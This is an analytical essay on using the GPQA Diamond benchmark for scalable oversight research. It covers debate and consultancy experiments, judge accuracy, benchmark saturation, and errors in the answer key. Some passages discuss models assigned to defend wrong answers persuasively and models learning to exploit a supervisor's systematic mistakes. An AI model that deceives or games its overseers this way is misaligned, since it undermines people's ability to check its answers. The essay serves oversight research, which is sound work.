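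Rein did not count this as evidence against debate. If non-programmers can see through nearly every dishonest consultant, there is little deception left for a second debater to expose, so the experiment can't test whether debate helps. The samples were also tiny. Rein's team dropped the project, and Rein concluded that such research needs models trained to mislead persuasively.

Weak debaters can't be the whole explanation, however. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* repeated the closed-task experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with seven debaters that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that strong understand such problems well, yet debate still did not consistently beat the unaided judge. Judges had become more accurate on QuALITY as the debaters became more persuasive, but they did not on GSM8K.

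The closed tasks give debaters no text to quote. Kenton and colleagues point out that in the QuALITY experiments of Khan and colleagues, verified quotations alone helped model judges more than quotations and arguments together. Without a hidden text, debate loses the main source of that benefit. On GPQA, the judge has to decide between two unsupported accounts of chemistry, which are hard to check because the questions are "Google-proof", meaning they were chosen so that the decisive knowledge is hard to look up.

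This explanation fits the results best, since the same models did better as debaters and judges when there was a text. But the two types of task also differ in how much the unaided judge knows at the start. It knows almost nothing about a story it has not read, so any information helps, whereas on MMLU or GSM8K it already knows a good deal, and debaters can persuade it to abandon a correct answer. GPQA could separate these explanations better than any other set in the study, because the unaided judge faces the same questions whether or not the debaters have an explanation to quote. But Kenton and colleagues tested significance only for whole groups of tasks.

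### A model's score and a judge's success

GPQA is best known as a test of model capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) asked whether it measures anything else, as part of a critique of research that presents ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. The paper examined GPQA and QuALITY as the two question sets commonly used for scalable oversight, and quoted the GPQA paper's statement that the set's difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments".

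They first gave each model a capabilities score. They arranged the results of the models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, in a matrix *B* with one row per model, and rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the direction $PC_1$ along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. For model *i*,

$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

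This single number captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this number and by their scores on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |

Ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure GPQA is as much a capability benchmark as any of them. Ren and colleagues concluded that GPQA scores provide little information beyond a model's general capability. They also argued that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways of getting better answers to questions.

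The correlations are convincing, but they concern models taking the test alone, while an oversight experiment uses the questions to score a judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes the earlier debate studies as measuring the effect of debate on the judge's accuracy relative to consultancy. The model is the same in both conditions, so its capability cannot explain the difference. We would also expect scores on a good testbed to rise with capability, because it is meant to contain questions that strong systems answer correctly and weak ones don't.

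Still, the criticism applies to any study that reports only how often the judge ended up with the right answer. Suppose a model proposes an answer and is right with probability *a*. The judge accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, and picks the other of two options after rejecting one. Then

$$\text{judge's accuracy} = a\,t + (1-a)(1-f)$$

A judge who accepts 90% of all answers, right or wrong, cannot tell them apart. This judge scores 58% with a model that is right 60% of the time and 86% with a model that is right 95% of the time. Supervision has not improved, and Ren and colleagues' complaint would apply to a paper that reported the 86% as a success for oversight.

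The experimenter wants to know the difference between *t* and *f*. For judges in Kenton and colleagues' open consultancies, this difference was close to zero, which the judges' overall accuracy would not have revealed. Measuring *f* requires enough wrong answers the model will defend, and a model's high score on GPQA doesn't show how a judge would respond to those answers.

### How often researchers have tried oversight on GPQA

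Oversight experiments on GPQA seem to be very rare. The only clear examples are Kenton and colleagues' study and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Both used language models as judges.

Jiang and colleagues obtained wrong answers without instructing a model to lie. They gave the questions to two models and kept those that only one model answered correctly. This left 126 GPQA questions for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 101 for the Chinese models GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model therefore began by arguing for the answer it had chosen.

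They compared debate with their own method, disagreement resolution, in which the two models work together. For up to five rounds, each model identifies the crux of the disagreement and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. In double consultancy, the judge reads arguments that the two models write independently. The table gives accuracy on the GPQA questions.

| Models | Judge | Judge alone | Better model alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
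|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | 24.6% | 60.3% | 60.9% | 63.9% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma 3 4B | 26.2% | 60.3% | 52.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-4o-mini | 22.8% | 65.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemma 3 4B | 22.8% | 65.4% | 45.2% | 46.8% | 74.3% |

In most rows, the judge's accuracy more than doubles after a debate, but nearly all of that gain comes from having fewer answers to choose from. The judge alone chose among all the options, while after a debate it chose between two, one of which was right, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Gemma 3 4B did no better than that. GPT-4o-mini did, but it beat a rule of always believing the better model by less than four points, which is within the margin of error for samples of this size.

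Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model was correct about half the time, so that trusting the better one would not help. GPT-4o-mini judged 56.5% of the debates correctly with the first pair of models and 61.8% with the second. Gemma 3 4B judged about 43% correctly with both pairs. As in 2024, a weak model judge gained little or nothing from debates about graduate science.

Disagreement resolution did better than debate in every row, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four. But it is doubtful how far this counts as oversight. Across GPQA and two other question sets, the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so the judge had little effect on the result. The score measures how often two fairly honest models can resolve a disagreement between themselves.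 That is useful, but a judge who accepts whatever they agree on has no protection if both are wrong or both are lying. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably.

Rein and Michael, who had helped to make GPQA, returned to QuALITY for their debate training study with Arnesen in September 2024, ten months after GPQA came out. Rein's human judges worked on code. Others who wanted human judges chose school and university exams. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people assessed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. The model was right 46% of the time. People who criticised its answers reached 53%, and people who assessed critiques of the answers reached 56%. Rein's team designed GPQA for judges who are skilled in another field and have a search engine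 and AI debaters who know the subject. No published study appears to have given GPQA questions to such judges.

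## 2024 to 2026: models overtake the experts, and what this removes

The best time for such an experiment was the summer of 2024. When GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 was barely better at the questions than the non-experts. By May 2024, OpenAI's newer GPT-4o got about half of the Diamond questions right, well above the non-experts but well below specialists. That lasted until 12 September, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. o1 scored 77.3% on the Diamond questions and was the first model to beat the people with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited to answer them. They had scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

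The best model therefore scored between the non-experts and the experts for about ten months. For the first few months, its score was so close to the non-experts' that they had little to gain from consulting it.

The exact end of the period is uncertain. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, an independent leaderboard, lists o1 at 73.2%. With 198 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so o1 may only have matched the experts' 70%. By OpenAI's figures, o1 was much better at physics (92.8%) than at biology (69.2%) or chemistry (64.7%). The experts' score is an average over all three subjects, so chemists may well have stayed ahead in chemistry for some months more. An experimenter in late 2024 could have kept the chemistry questions and dropped the physics ones, but nobody appears to have tried this.

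Two years after GPQA's release, OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 96.5% on 19 November 2026. Those two scores differ by less than half a question. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its composite index in September 2026 for the same reason.

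Saturation is a smaller problem for people who only want to rank models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes classic reasoning benchmarks as text-only, easy to grade, short, and limited to tasks that human experts do better than AI. It advises benchmark makers to drop at least one of these requirements. They can drop the last, for instance, by setting unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. Sandwiching experiments still need experts who do better than the model, because that is how researchers find out whether the model fooled the non-experts.

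### Experts can no longer act as referees

In the original design, experts inspect what the non-experts and the model produced together and say where it is wrong. An expert checking GPT-6 Astra's answers to the Diamond questions would get about 70% of the questions right alone, while the model gets 96.3%. Even if the expert knew the answer to every question the model missed, the expert would correct the model on 3.7% of the questions and wrongly disagree with it on 30%. When the two disagree, the expert is therefore right at most about one time in nine.

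The answer key is more reliable than an expert taking the test, because the question writers built each question around something they already knew and other experts checked the result. Experimenters can therefore still use the key to grade a model that outperforms most experts, but only on those 198 questions, and only by checking which option the model chose. They need experts who are at least as good as the model to judge whether an argument in a debate is valid, or to produce another 200 questions of the same kind.

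*Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, by Anthropic's alignment researchers, lists the resulting difficulties. Experts may disagree about the answer to a hard problem even though they all believe there is one, which makes their verdicts noisy. Their labour is also expensive. Worst of all, they may make systematic errors that a capable model can learn to predict. The paper compares such a model to a student who learns to give the answers that a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct, knowing that some of them are wrong.

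To study this, the Anthropic researchers want testbeds that start from a correct reward signal, so that experimenters can see when a model begins to exploit a faulty one. A reliable answer key provides such a signal. But training a model to exploit a supervisor's mistakes also requires questions on which the exploitable answer differs from the one the model would have given anyway, and a supervisor who cannot tell the two answers apart.

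### Copying the model is hard to beat

A judge who accepts every answer from GPT-6 Astra without reading the question scores 96.3%. If the judge only has to get the right answer, no oversight method can add more than 3.7 points.

In practice most methods would subtract something. With *a*, *t* and *f* as before (the chances that the model is right, that the judge accepts a right answer and that the judge accepts a wrong one), reviewing the answers to two-option questions beats copying them only if

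$$a\,t + (1-a)(1-f) > a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{1-f}{1-t} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The fraction on the left is how many times more likely the judge is to reject a wrong answer than a right one. With GPT-4o, which was right about half the time, the threshold on the right was about 1, so a judge with even a slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones would do better than copying the model's answers. The threshold was 3.4 with o1 and is 26 with GPT-6 Astra.

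A judge who catches 70% of the model's errors and wrongly rejects only 3% of its correct answers would be an excellent supervisor by any ordinary standard, especially without knowing the subject. Yet the judge's accuracy would be 96.0%, slightly lower than if they had copied the model's answers. Catching 70% of errors could matter a great deal if the errors were dangerous, but it would appear as a small loss in GPQA accuracy.

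### The share of the gap closed passes 100%

The share of the gap closed has the opposite fault, making poor supervision look excellent. Its value depends on the scores of unaided judges and experts on Diamond, and researchers have better figures for the experts than for the non-experts.

The experts OpenAI recruited scored about 70%, and they are the most useful expert baseline because they had no part in choosing the questions. LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, lists 81.3% for the original validators. Non-experts scored 34% on the extended set, which is probably a little too high for Diamond because Diamond is harder. Guessing would give 25%. The table shows how much of the gap a judge closes by copying GPT-6 Astra.

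| Expert baseline | Non-expert baseline | Share of the gap closed by copying |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (new experts) | 34% | 173% |
| 70% (new experts) | 25% | 158% |
| 81.3% (original validators) | 34% | 132% |
| 81.3% (original validators) | 25% | 127% |

Every row is above 100%. Even a judge who does worse than the model alone can score that high. Suppose the judge reads a debate, overrules the model on many questions where it was right, and ends up at 80%. With baselines of 70% and 34%, that judge is 16 points less accurate than the model but has still closed 128% of the gap.

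The scores in the rows differ largely because of how Rein's team selected the questions. A question could enter Diamond only if at least one of its two validators had chosen the recorded answer, so the validators could not have scored below 50%, even by guessing. OpenAI tested experts whose answers had not influenced the selection, and they scored about 11 points lower. Some of that difference may be due to who the experts were and how hard they tried, but selection alone would produce a drop.

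For non-experts, selection lowers the score. As Vals AI describes the rule, no more than one of the three non-experts could have answered a Diamond question correctly, so their score on Diamond cannot exceed 33%, whatever they knew. If all three had guessed among the four options, the chance that none was right would be $(3/4)^3 = 27/64$, and the chance that exactly one was right would be $3 \times (1/4) \times (3/4)^2$, which is also 27/64. Half the questions that pass the rule would therefore have one correct guess in three and half would have none, so the guessers would score 1/6, or about 17%, on the selected questions. A new group of guessers would score 25% on the same questions.

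If an experimenter used the original non-experts' Diamond score as the unaided baseline, judges would appear to improve by several points even when the help they received was worthless. Testing new non-experts removes that bias, but a new test of experts would only confirm that they score below the model.

Experts scored 65% and non-experts 34% on all 546 questions, but *Artificial Analysis' page* mistakenly lists these as the human scores on the 198 Diamond questions.

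### Model judges may know the answers already

Because human judges are slow and expensive, most experiments since 2024 have used weak language models instead. Such models were easy to find in 2024. GPT-3.5, one of the judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, gets 30.6% of the Diamond questions right in Vals AI's runs, about as many as a non-expert.

Even weak recent models score well on GPQA Diamond. OpenRouter lists one that scores 84.8%, far above the PhDs that OpenAI recruited, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent per question. Gemini 3 Flash, which Elasky and colleagues used as the weaker judge on a set of abstract puzzles, solved only 12.5% of those puzzles by itself but scores 87.9% on GPQA Diamond. An experiment that used such a judge on GPQA Diamond would mostly measure what the judge knows about chemistry.

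Researchers can choose older or smaller judges, such as GPT-4o mini, which scores 44.2%, or they can switch off a newer model's reasoning, which lowers Grok 4.1 Fast's score from 84.3% to 65.2%. But switching off reasoning also prevents the judge from thinking at length about the debate, which is part of what it is supposed to contribute.

The capability gap can also be too small in experiments designed to have one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives this as its main limitation. For the proprietary models, the debater was only slightly more capable than the judges, which may partly explain the mixed results with model judges.

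A judge's training data may also include the test questions or their answers. This contamination is hard to rule out for a benchmark that has been public since 2023. OpenRouter warns that some GPQA questions may eventually end up in training data and that no public benchmark can guarantee otherwise. Artificial Analysis has doubled the weight of private test sets in its index, to 40%, to make the index harder to game. Neither the warning nor the reweighting is evidence that any particular model has memorised GPQA.

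Epoch AI compared the published GPQA scores of eight models, each from a different developer, with its own measurements and found no significant differences. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. This is good evidence that developers were not exaggerating their scores, but it has no bearing on contamination, because a model that had memorised the answers would do equally well whoever gave it the test.

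Contamination would damage an oversight experiment because a judge that has memorized the answer does not need the debaters, and a debater that has memorized it without understanding it has to make up reasons for it, as GPT-4 would have had to in 2023.

Khan and colleagues could check for memorisation of their stories by confirming that unaided judges did no better than chance. The same test can't identify memorisation on GPQA, because a judge that scores 85% unaided may have memorised the answer key or may know the science. The difference hardly matters for the experiment, since the judge doesn't need help in either case. Human judges have not memorised the answers, though one with a search engine might find a question posted online with its answer.

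### Seven errors are too few to compare two methods

With open roles, a judge can catch only the model's own errors. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on 198 questions, so it disagrees with the answer key on about 7, and some of those may be errors in the key.

Suppose that judges catch 50% of a model's errors in consultancy and 70% in debate. That would be a large improvement, and an experimenter would want a good chance of detecting it. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two rates and $\bar p$ their average. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level, the number of errors needed in each condition is

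$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7, *n* is 93.

| Model | Score on Diamond | Errors on 198 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 98 |
| o1 | 77.3% | 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 7 |

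Diamond was just big enough for this comparison when GPT-4o was the supervised model. It became too small once models scored above about 53%, so by this standard it had already stopped being useful for testing the best models when o1 overtook the experts.

With 7 errors per condition, only an extreme difference could be statistically significant. If judges caught all 7 in debate, they would have to catch no more than 2 in consultancy for the difference to be significant on an exact test. Having 20 people judge each error would produce 140 judgments per condition and a precise estimate of how people handle those seven questions. It would be weak evidence of how they would handle other questions, because a single confusing question could mislead all 20.

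Writing more questions is the obvious solution, but it is expensive. To collect 93 errors from GPT-6 Astra, an experimenter would need about 2,500 questions of the same difficulty, and more for the next model. Rein's team spent about $120,000 to produce 198 Diamond questions, so at that rate 2,500 would cost roughly $1.5 million.

### What still works

Non-experts have not learned more chemistry because AI has improved, so there is no reason to expect them to do much better on GPQA unaided than they did in 2023. Experimenters would now have to define "unaided" more carefully, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. But GPQA still meets the condition that was most expensive to establish, that a capable judge cannot solve the task alone.

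Experimenters can also avoid the shortage of errors by assigning which side the model argues. If they toss a coin for each of the 198 questions, the model has to defend about 99 wrong answers, just above the 93 that the calculation requires, and this number does not fall as the model improves. Each question has three wrong options, so there are 594 false answers to choose from. A stronger model should also defend them better than the models that Rein's judges saw through in 2024, provided it does not refuse to argue for an answer it would otherwise reject.

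This is a narrower test than supervising the model's own mistakes. The model could have avoided an assigned error, so its opponent can usually find the right answer. When the model is honestly mistaken, its opponent may be mistaken too. Kenton and colleagues' judges found the models' own errors harder to catch than assigned ones, and the few errors that remain at 96% accuracy are likely to be harder still.

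Experiments with assigned roles also have an unrealistic frequency of errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that oversight of a deployed model often consists of one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as in consultancy. That person sees a long run of correct answers and then a wrong one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes consultancy experiments as situations that can induce automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system recommends. Judges who know that half of the consultants are lying have been warned against this bias, but users of a model with 96% accuracy have had no such warning. Experiments with assigned roles are therefore good for comparing two methods under attack, but they give poor estimates of how often a method would fail in use.

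Experts can also serve as the judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for oversight research, suggests debates about difficult code or factual claims with human experts judging. On GPQA, a chemist who would score about 70% alone could judge a debate between two copies of a model that scores 96%, and the answer key would show whether the chemist had been misled. This is closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for than having a physicist judge chemistry, because even the person with the best available training needs help. The experiment could not have been done with GPT-4, which knew less than the chemist. It would still need to assign one copy of the model to argue for a wrong answer.

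Researchers don't have to supervise the best model. GPT-4o still gets half of the Diamond questions wrong, and the experts still do better. Open-weight models of similar strength, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which scores 50%, will remain available after companies retire their older products. A researcher could run the summer 2024 experiment today, with human judges, on the same questions.

### Whether a test on weaker models is worth having

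*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers the best defence of such experiments. The researchers assembled several sets of expert-checked solutions with the errors marked. Models already matched or beat individual experts on most of these sets, so the researchers had to explain why the sets were still useful. They argue that an experiment needs a weak judge, a stronger model that still makes mistakes, and a reliable answer key. The judge can be a non-expert or a small model, and the stronger model can be of intermediate ability. The experiment can still test whether a method helps that judge supervise that model, even if some other model has reached the top of the scale.

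This is correct as a point about experimental design. It also lets researchers run a series of tests in which the supervised model gets stronger while the judge stays the same, then cautiously extrapolate the trend to models they cannot yet test.

Recchia and colleagues concede, however, that sets which no model has yet saturated are "of particular utility", because methods that work on them may be more likely to generalise to future systems. Their account of debate gives a good reason for this. Suppose that two debaters must say which word is most likely to come next in a document. A model can identify the likeliest word from thousands of faint statistical cues that it cannot put into words, but a less likely word is easy to defend. A debater trying to win will argue for the less likely word. On easy questions the true answer usually has the best explanation, so debate rewards honesty. When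 a model recognises patterns that it cannot explain, debate may reward the more defensible answer instead.

They also expect that as questions get harder, debaters become less certain of the truth, and judges who are out of their depth rely on shortcuts, such as trusting the more fluent speaker. If these problems appear mainly on questions at the limit of what models can do, a method could pass every test with GPT-4o on GPQA and fail with a system working at its own limit. An experiment on questions below that limit can show that a method is bad, or that it works for a certain gap between judge and model, but it gives much weaker grounds for trusting the method at the frontier.

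Shah and colleagues raise a separate objection about the judge. They think the field's core difficulty is designing studies that imitate the gap between people and superhuman AI. Like Kenton and colleagues, they think hiding a text from the judge captures only part of that gap, and they add persuasiveness to the things it leaves out. Using a weaker language model as the judge may capture some of what is missing, but such a judge may follow arguments too poorly to give a useful verdict, and its weaknesses may not resemble those of people facing a superhuman system. For example, a person who knows no chemistry can still notice that a debater has dodged a question, but a small model that knows no chemistry may not.

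They also cite Irving and Askell's 2019 argument that debate amplifies a judge's ability only once that ability exceeds some minimum. If people are above this threshold and small models are below it, debate will fail in experiments with small models even though it would have worked with people. Only experiments with people can show whether people are above the threshold.

The result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 study of belief revision, gives this limited support. The gap between debaters and judges was narrow for some of the models, so the comparison is not a clean test of whether models can stand in for people. The task was also simple in structure and hard only because it required specialist knowledge, as many GPQA questions are. Still, a researcher who had used only model judges would have gotten the wrong impression of how people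 respond to debate.

Recchia and colleagues' defence therefore holds up much better when the weak judges are human non-experts than when they are small models. With human non-experts, a saturated set still provides a real difference in expertise, and the main doubt is whether the results extend to stronger models. With small models, another doubt is whether the results apply to people at all. A failure is especially hard to interpret, because either the method or the judge may be the cause. Success is more informative, since a method that helps a judge with poor reasoning has some chance of helping a better one, though people might fall for tricks that don't work on small models.

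Shah and colleagues were more hopeful about GPQA itself in 2025. They noted that AI systems had begun to give answers to its questions that even experts found hard to assess, and they called this an opportunity to study oversight by experiment. They also described the opportunity as narrow, because debate adds nothing to ordinary human feedback when a task is too easy, and training models to debate never gets started when the task is too hard for them. GPQA was nearly too hard for GPT-4, but two years later it was nearly too easy for GPT-5.2, which scored 92%.

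## 2024 to 2026: errors in the answer key near the ceiling

GPT-6 Astra disagrees with the GPQA Diamond answer key on about 7 questions, and the key may be wrong on some of them. A few wrong answers in the key hardly mattered when models failed half the questions, but now there may be as many of them as there are model errors.

Rein had expected errors in the answer key. In 2024, people on Twitter found a mistake in one of the physics questions and wondered whether they could trust the rest. Rein replied that many more questions probably contained mistakes, perhaps up to a third of those his team had collected.

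### How many questions are sound

Expert validators agreed with the key 65% of the time on the extended set, so at most 35% of the questions could be faulty. Allowing for mistakes the validators admitted raises agreement to 74% and lowers that maximum to 26%.

Rein estimated that between 74% and 100% of the questions in Diamond are sound. The upper figure takes the agreement that Rein's team required for Diamond at face value, but a validator can arrive at the recorded answer for a wrong reason. Rein guessed that this was rare but had not measured it, and could think of no way to do so except having writers and validators discuss every question together.

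Some arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Let *s* be the share of sound questions in the extended set, *u* the chance that a validator agrees with the key on a sound question, and *v* the chance of agreement on a faulty one. If both validators must agree, independently of each other, then

$$\text{sound share of Diamond} = \frac{s\,u^2}{s\,u^2 + (1-s)\,v^2}, \qquad s\,u + (1-s)\,v = 0.65$$

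With *s* at its pessimistic value of 0.74, about 97% of Diamond is sound if validators match the key of a faulty question only as often as a guesser would (*v* = 0.25). The figure drops to 85% if writers and validators share enough misconceptions to agree on half of the faulty questions. Rein's lower bound of 74% corresponds to the case where experts agree on faulty questions as often as on sound ones, so their agreement is no evidence that a question is sound.

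The rule that most non-experts must fail a question, by contrast, slightly raises the share of faulty questions, because non-experts are more likely to fail a question with a wrong key. In the first case, it would raise the share from 3.4% to about 4%.

### A faulty question with a usable answer

The physics question that people had complained about concerns a depolarizing channel, a process that scrambles a quantum state with some probability. Physicists write what such a channel does to a state ρ as

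$$\mathcal{E}(\rho) = \sum_i A_i\,\rho\,A_i^\dagger, \qquad \sum_i A_i^\dagger A_i = I$$

The $A_i$ are called Kraus operators. The second equation, the completeness condition, ensures that probabilities still add up to 1 after the channel acts.

The question refers to the Kraus operators of the *state*, but only channels have Kraus operators. According to Rein, one of the operators also has the wrong coefficient, so a solver who goes straight to the calculation starts from a wrong number.

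A solver can still find the recorded answer by elimination. The output must be linear in ρ, which rules out any option where ρ appears squared. The operators of this channel are multiples of the identity and the three Pauli matrices, so completeness rules out any option where the weights of the four terms don't add up to 1.

The first validator admitted making a careless mistake, pointed out that the question could have been answered by elimination, and liked it. The second noticed the wrong wording, but too late for the writer to revise it. After GPQA came out, a physicist told Rein that the recorded answer was recognisably right despite the coefficient.

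Rein concluded that faulty questions limit how high a score a benchmark can usefully measure, but do not invalidate scores below that limit. If experts agree on 74% of a set, differences between models scoring below 74% are still meaningful. Above 74%, a model gains mostly by predicting question writers' mistakes, such as relying on a common misconception or mistyping a formula. Rein considered predicting these mistakes a useful skill, though it isn't knowledge of physics.

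If *e* is the share of faulty questions and *g* the chance that a model which knows the science matches the key on them anyway, its score will be

$$\text{highest score from knowledge} = (1-e) + e\,g$$

With 7 faulty questions in 198, a model that answers every sound question correctly would score 96.5% if it never matches the faulty keys, 97.3% if it matches a quarter of them by luck, and 100% if it always guesses the answer the writer had in mind. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which is about what a model with no gaps in its knowledge might score.

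That result also makes Rein's lower bound hard to believe. If 26% of Diamond, or about 51 questions, were faulty, GPT-6 Astra would have to match the key on at least 44 of them. It could do that if most of the faults were like the one in the quantum question, or if it had memorised the key, but would be very unlikely to if the recorded answers were wrong.

### Later checks of the key

The human validators who worked on *FindTheFlaws* for Recchia and colleagues marked 7 of the 198 Diamond questions as unreliable, or 3.5%.

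Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for bad keys without reading the questions. They collected the answers of 114 models and fitted a formula from the statistics of standardised testing to each question:

$$P(\text{model matches key}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here θ is the model's general ability, *b* the question's difficulty, *a* how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* the chance of matching the key by luck. The parameter *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key. Land and Bikel fitted each question once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. If the fit is better with *d* at 0, more capable models tend to match the recorded answer less often, as would happen if the key were wrong.

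GPT-5.4 weighed other models' arguments for and against each answer key and judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions across seven benchmarks to be mislabelled. The method also flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. Land and Bikel did not think anyone without the relevant training could settle these, so they treated all the GPQA keys as correct and counted the six as false alarms.

The six listed questions differ a great deal in how easily an expert could settle them. One asks how many times more silicon atoms one star's photosphere contains than another's. The key gives about 12.6 and the strong models' answer is about 3.9, so an astronomer could decide by redoing the calculation. Another asks what a chemist should do before simulating how an invented molecule binds to its target. The answer in the key is to run preliminary laboratory tests to find the most promising forms of the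 molecule, while the dissenting models' answer is to choose the most likely forms based on their physical properties. Competent chemists could disagree indefinitely about which answer is right.

A third question asks which molecule has a certain threefold symmetry that includes a mirror plane. The keyed answer is a rigid, flat molecule. The models choose triisopropyl borate, a flexible molecule that can be drawn in a shape with the same symmetry but doesn't have to keep it. The question's writer probably meant rigid molecules but didn't say so.

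*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) used disagreements between seven models and the answer key to flag four Diamond questions. On two of them, all seven models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. A manual check of three questions found one whose key was probably wrong, one that was ambiguous, and one that listed the same wrong option twice, which makes guessing easier but does not affect the key.

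*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), by an independent researcher, gives a much higher estimate, that at least 26% of Diamond questions are defective. It used two language models as judges, followed by calculations and manual review, and counted missing parameters and transcription mistakes as defects. Its summary gives two different figures for the other question set it covers, so the paper is weak evidence.

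| Check | How it found doubtful questions | Questions covered | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Human validators | 198 | 7 (3.5%) |
| Land and Bikel | Answer patterns of 114 models | 165 | 6 (3.6%) |
| *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* | Disagreement between seven models and the key | 198 | 4 (2.0%) |
| *Humanity's Last Hallucination* | Model judges, calculations, manual review | Diamond | at least 26% |

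The two checks counted different things, so the similar totals in the first two rows don't mean that they found the same questions. A reader who wants flawless wording will mark the quantum question as defective, but answer patterns won't reveal it if strong models find the intended answer. Answer patterns also pick up sound questions with a very tempting wrong option. Land and Bikel think this happened on GPQA, where weak models guess and stronger ones converge on the same plausible mistake.

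Even careful human readers have to judge when a challenging wrong option becomes an equally valid answer. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which describes a test of knowledge about British public health guidance, calls this judgment subjective. Its reviewers first worked in pairs on 150 questions and settled every disagreement as a group, then reviewed another 650 alone.

Methods based on models also miss many flaws. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), signals from models' answer probabilities found only two to four of the nine flaws that experts marked in a sample of 373 MMLU questions. Nine flaws are too few for a precise rate, but the result suggests that the lists for Diamond may be incomplete. The human count of 7 is the best single figure available, but the true number could well be a few higher or lower.

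### Comparing two methods with a noisy key

Whether 3.5% is too much depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. Suppose a judge must choose between the recorded answer and one wrong option, and picks the truly correct one with probability *q*. In a share *e* of the questions the key is reversed, so the option it marks as wrong is the right one. The judge then gets a point for being wrong. If judges are equally good on both kinds of question,

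$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q) = e + (1-2e)\,q$$

For two methods with true accuracies $q_1$ and $q_2$, the first term cancels:

$$\text{measured difference} = (1-2e)\,(q_1-q_2)$$

Errors in the answer key have two minor effects when *e* is 3.5%. A true advantage of 10 points for debate would appear as 9.3, and the experimenter would need about 16% more questions to detect it with the same reliability, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

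The loss is usually even smaller. When a key is wrong, the right answer is typically one of the three other options, and an experimenter who picks the second option at random from those three, as Kenton and colleagues did, will include it only one time in three. Otherwise both options are wrong, and the judge chooses between them by chance under either method. With random selection, the 10-point advantage would appear as about 9.5 points. Choosing the most tempting alternative makes the full reversal more likely, because that option may be the right answer when the key is wrong.

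Errors in the key don't change the measured share of the gap closed if the experimenter scores the experts with the same faulty key, because the factor $(1-2e)$ then shrinks the judge's gain and the distance to the experts by the same proportion. If the experimenter instead assumes that experts would score 100%, the errors do change the measured share.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* compares two ways of getting an answer from a model stopped after 1,500 tokens of reasoning. Either a separate small model reads the unfinished reasoning and answers, or the original model has to answer at once. On Diamond, the separate reader was 9.2 points more accurate on all the questions and 9.4 points more accurate without the four flagged ones. If all four keys had been reversed, the formula would predict an increase to about 9.6, so the result is about what we would expect from a mixture of bad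 keys and harmless faults.

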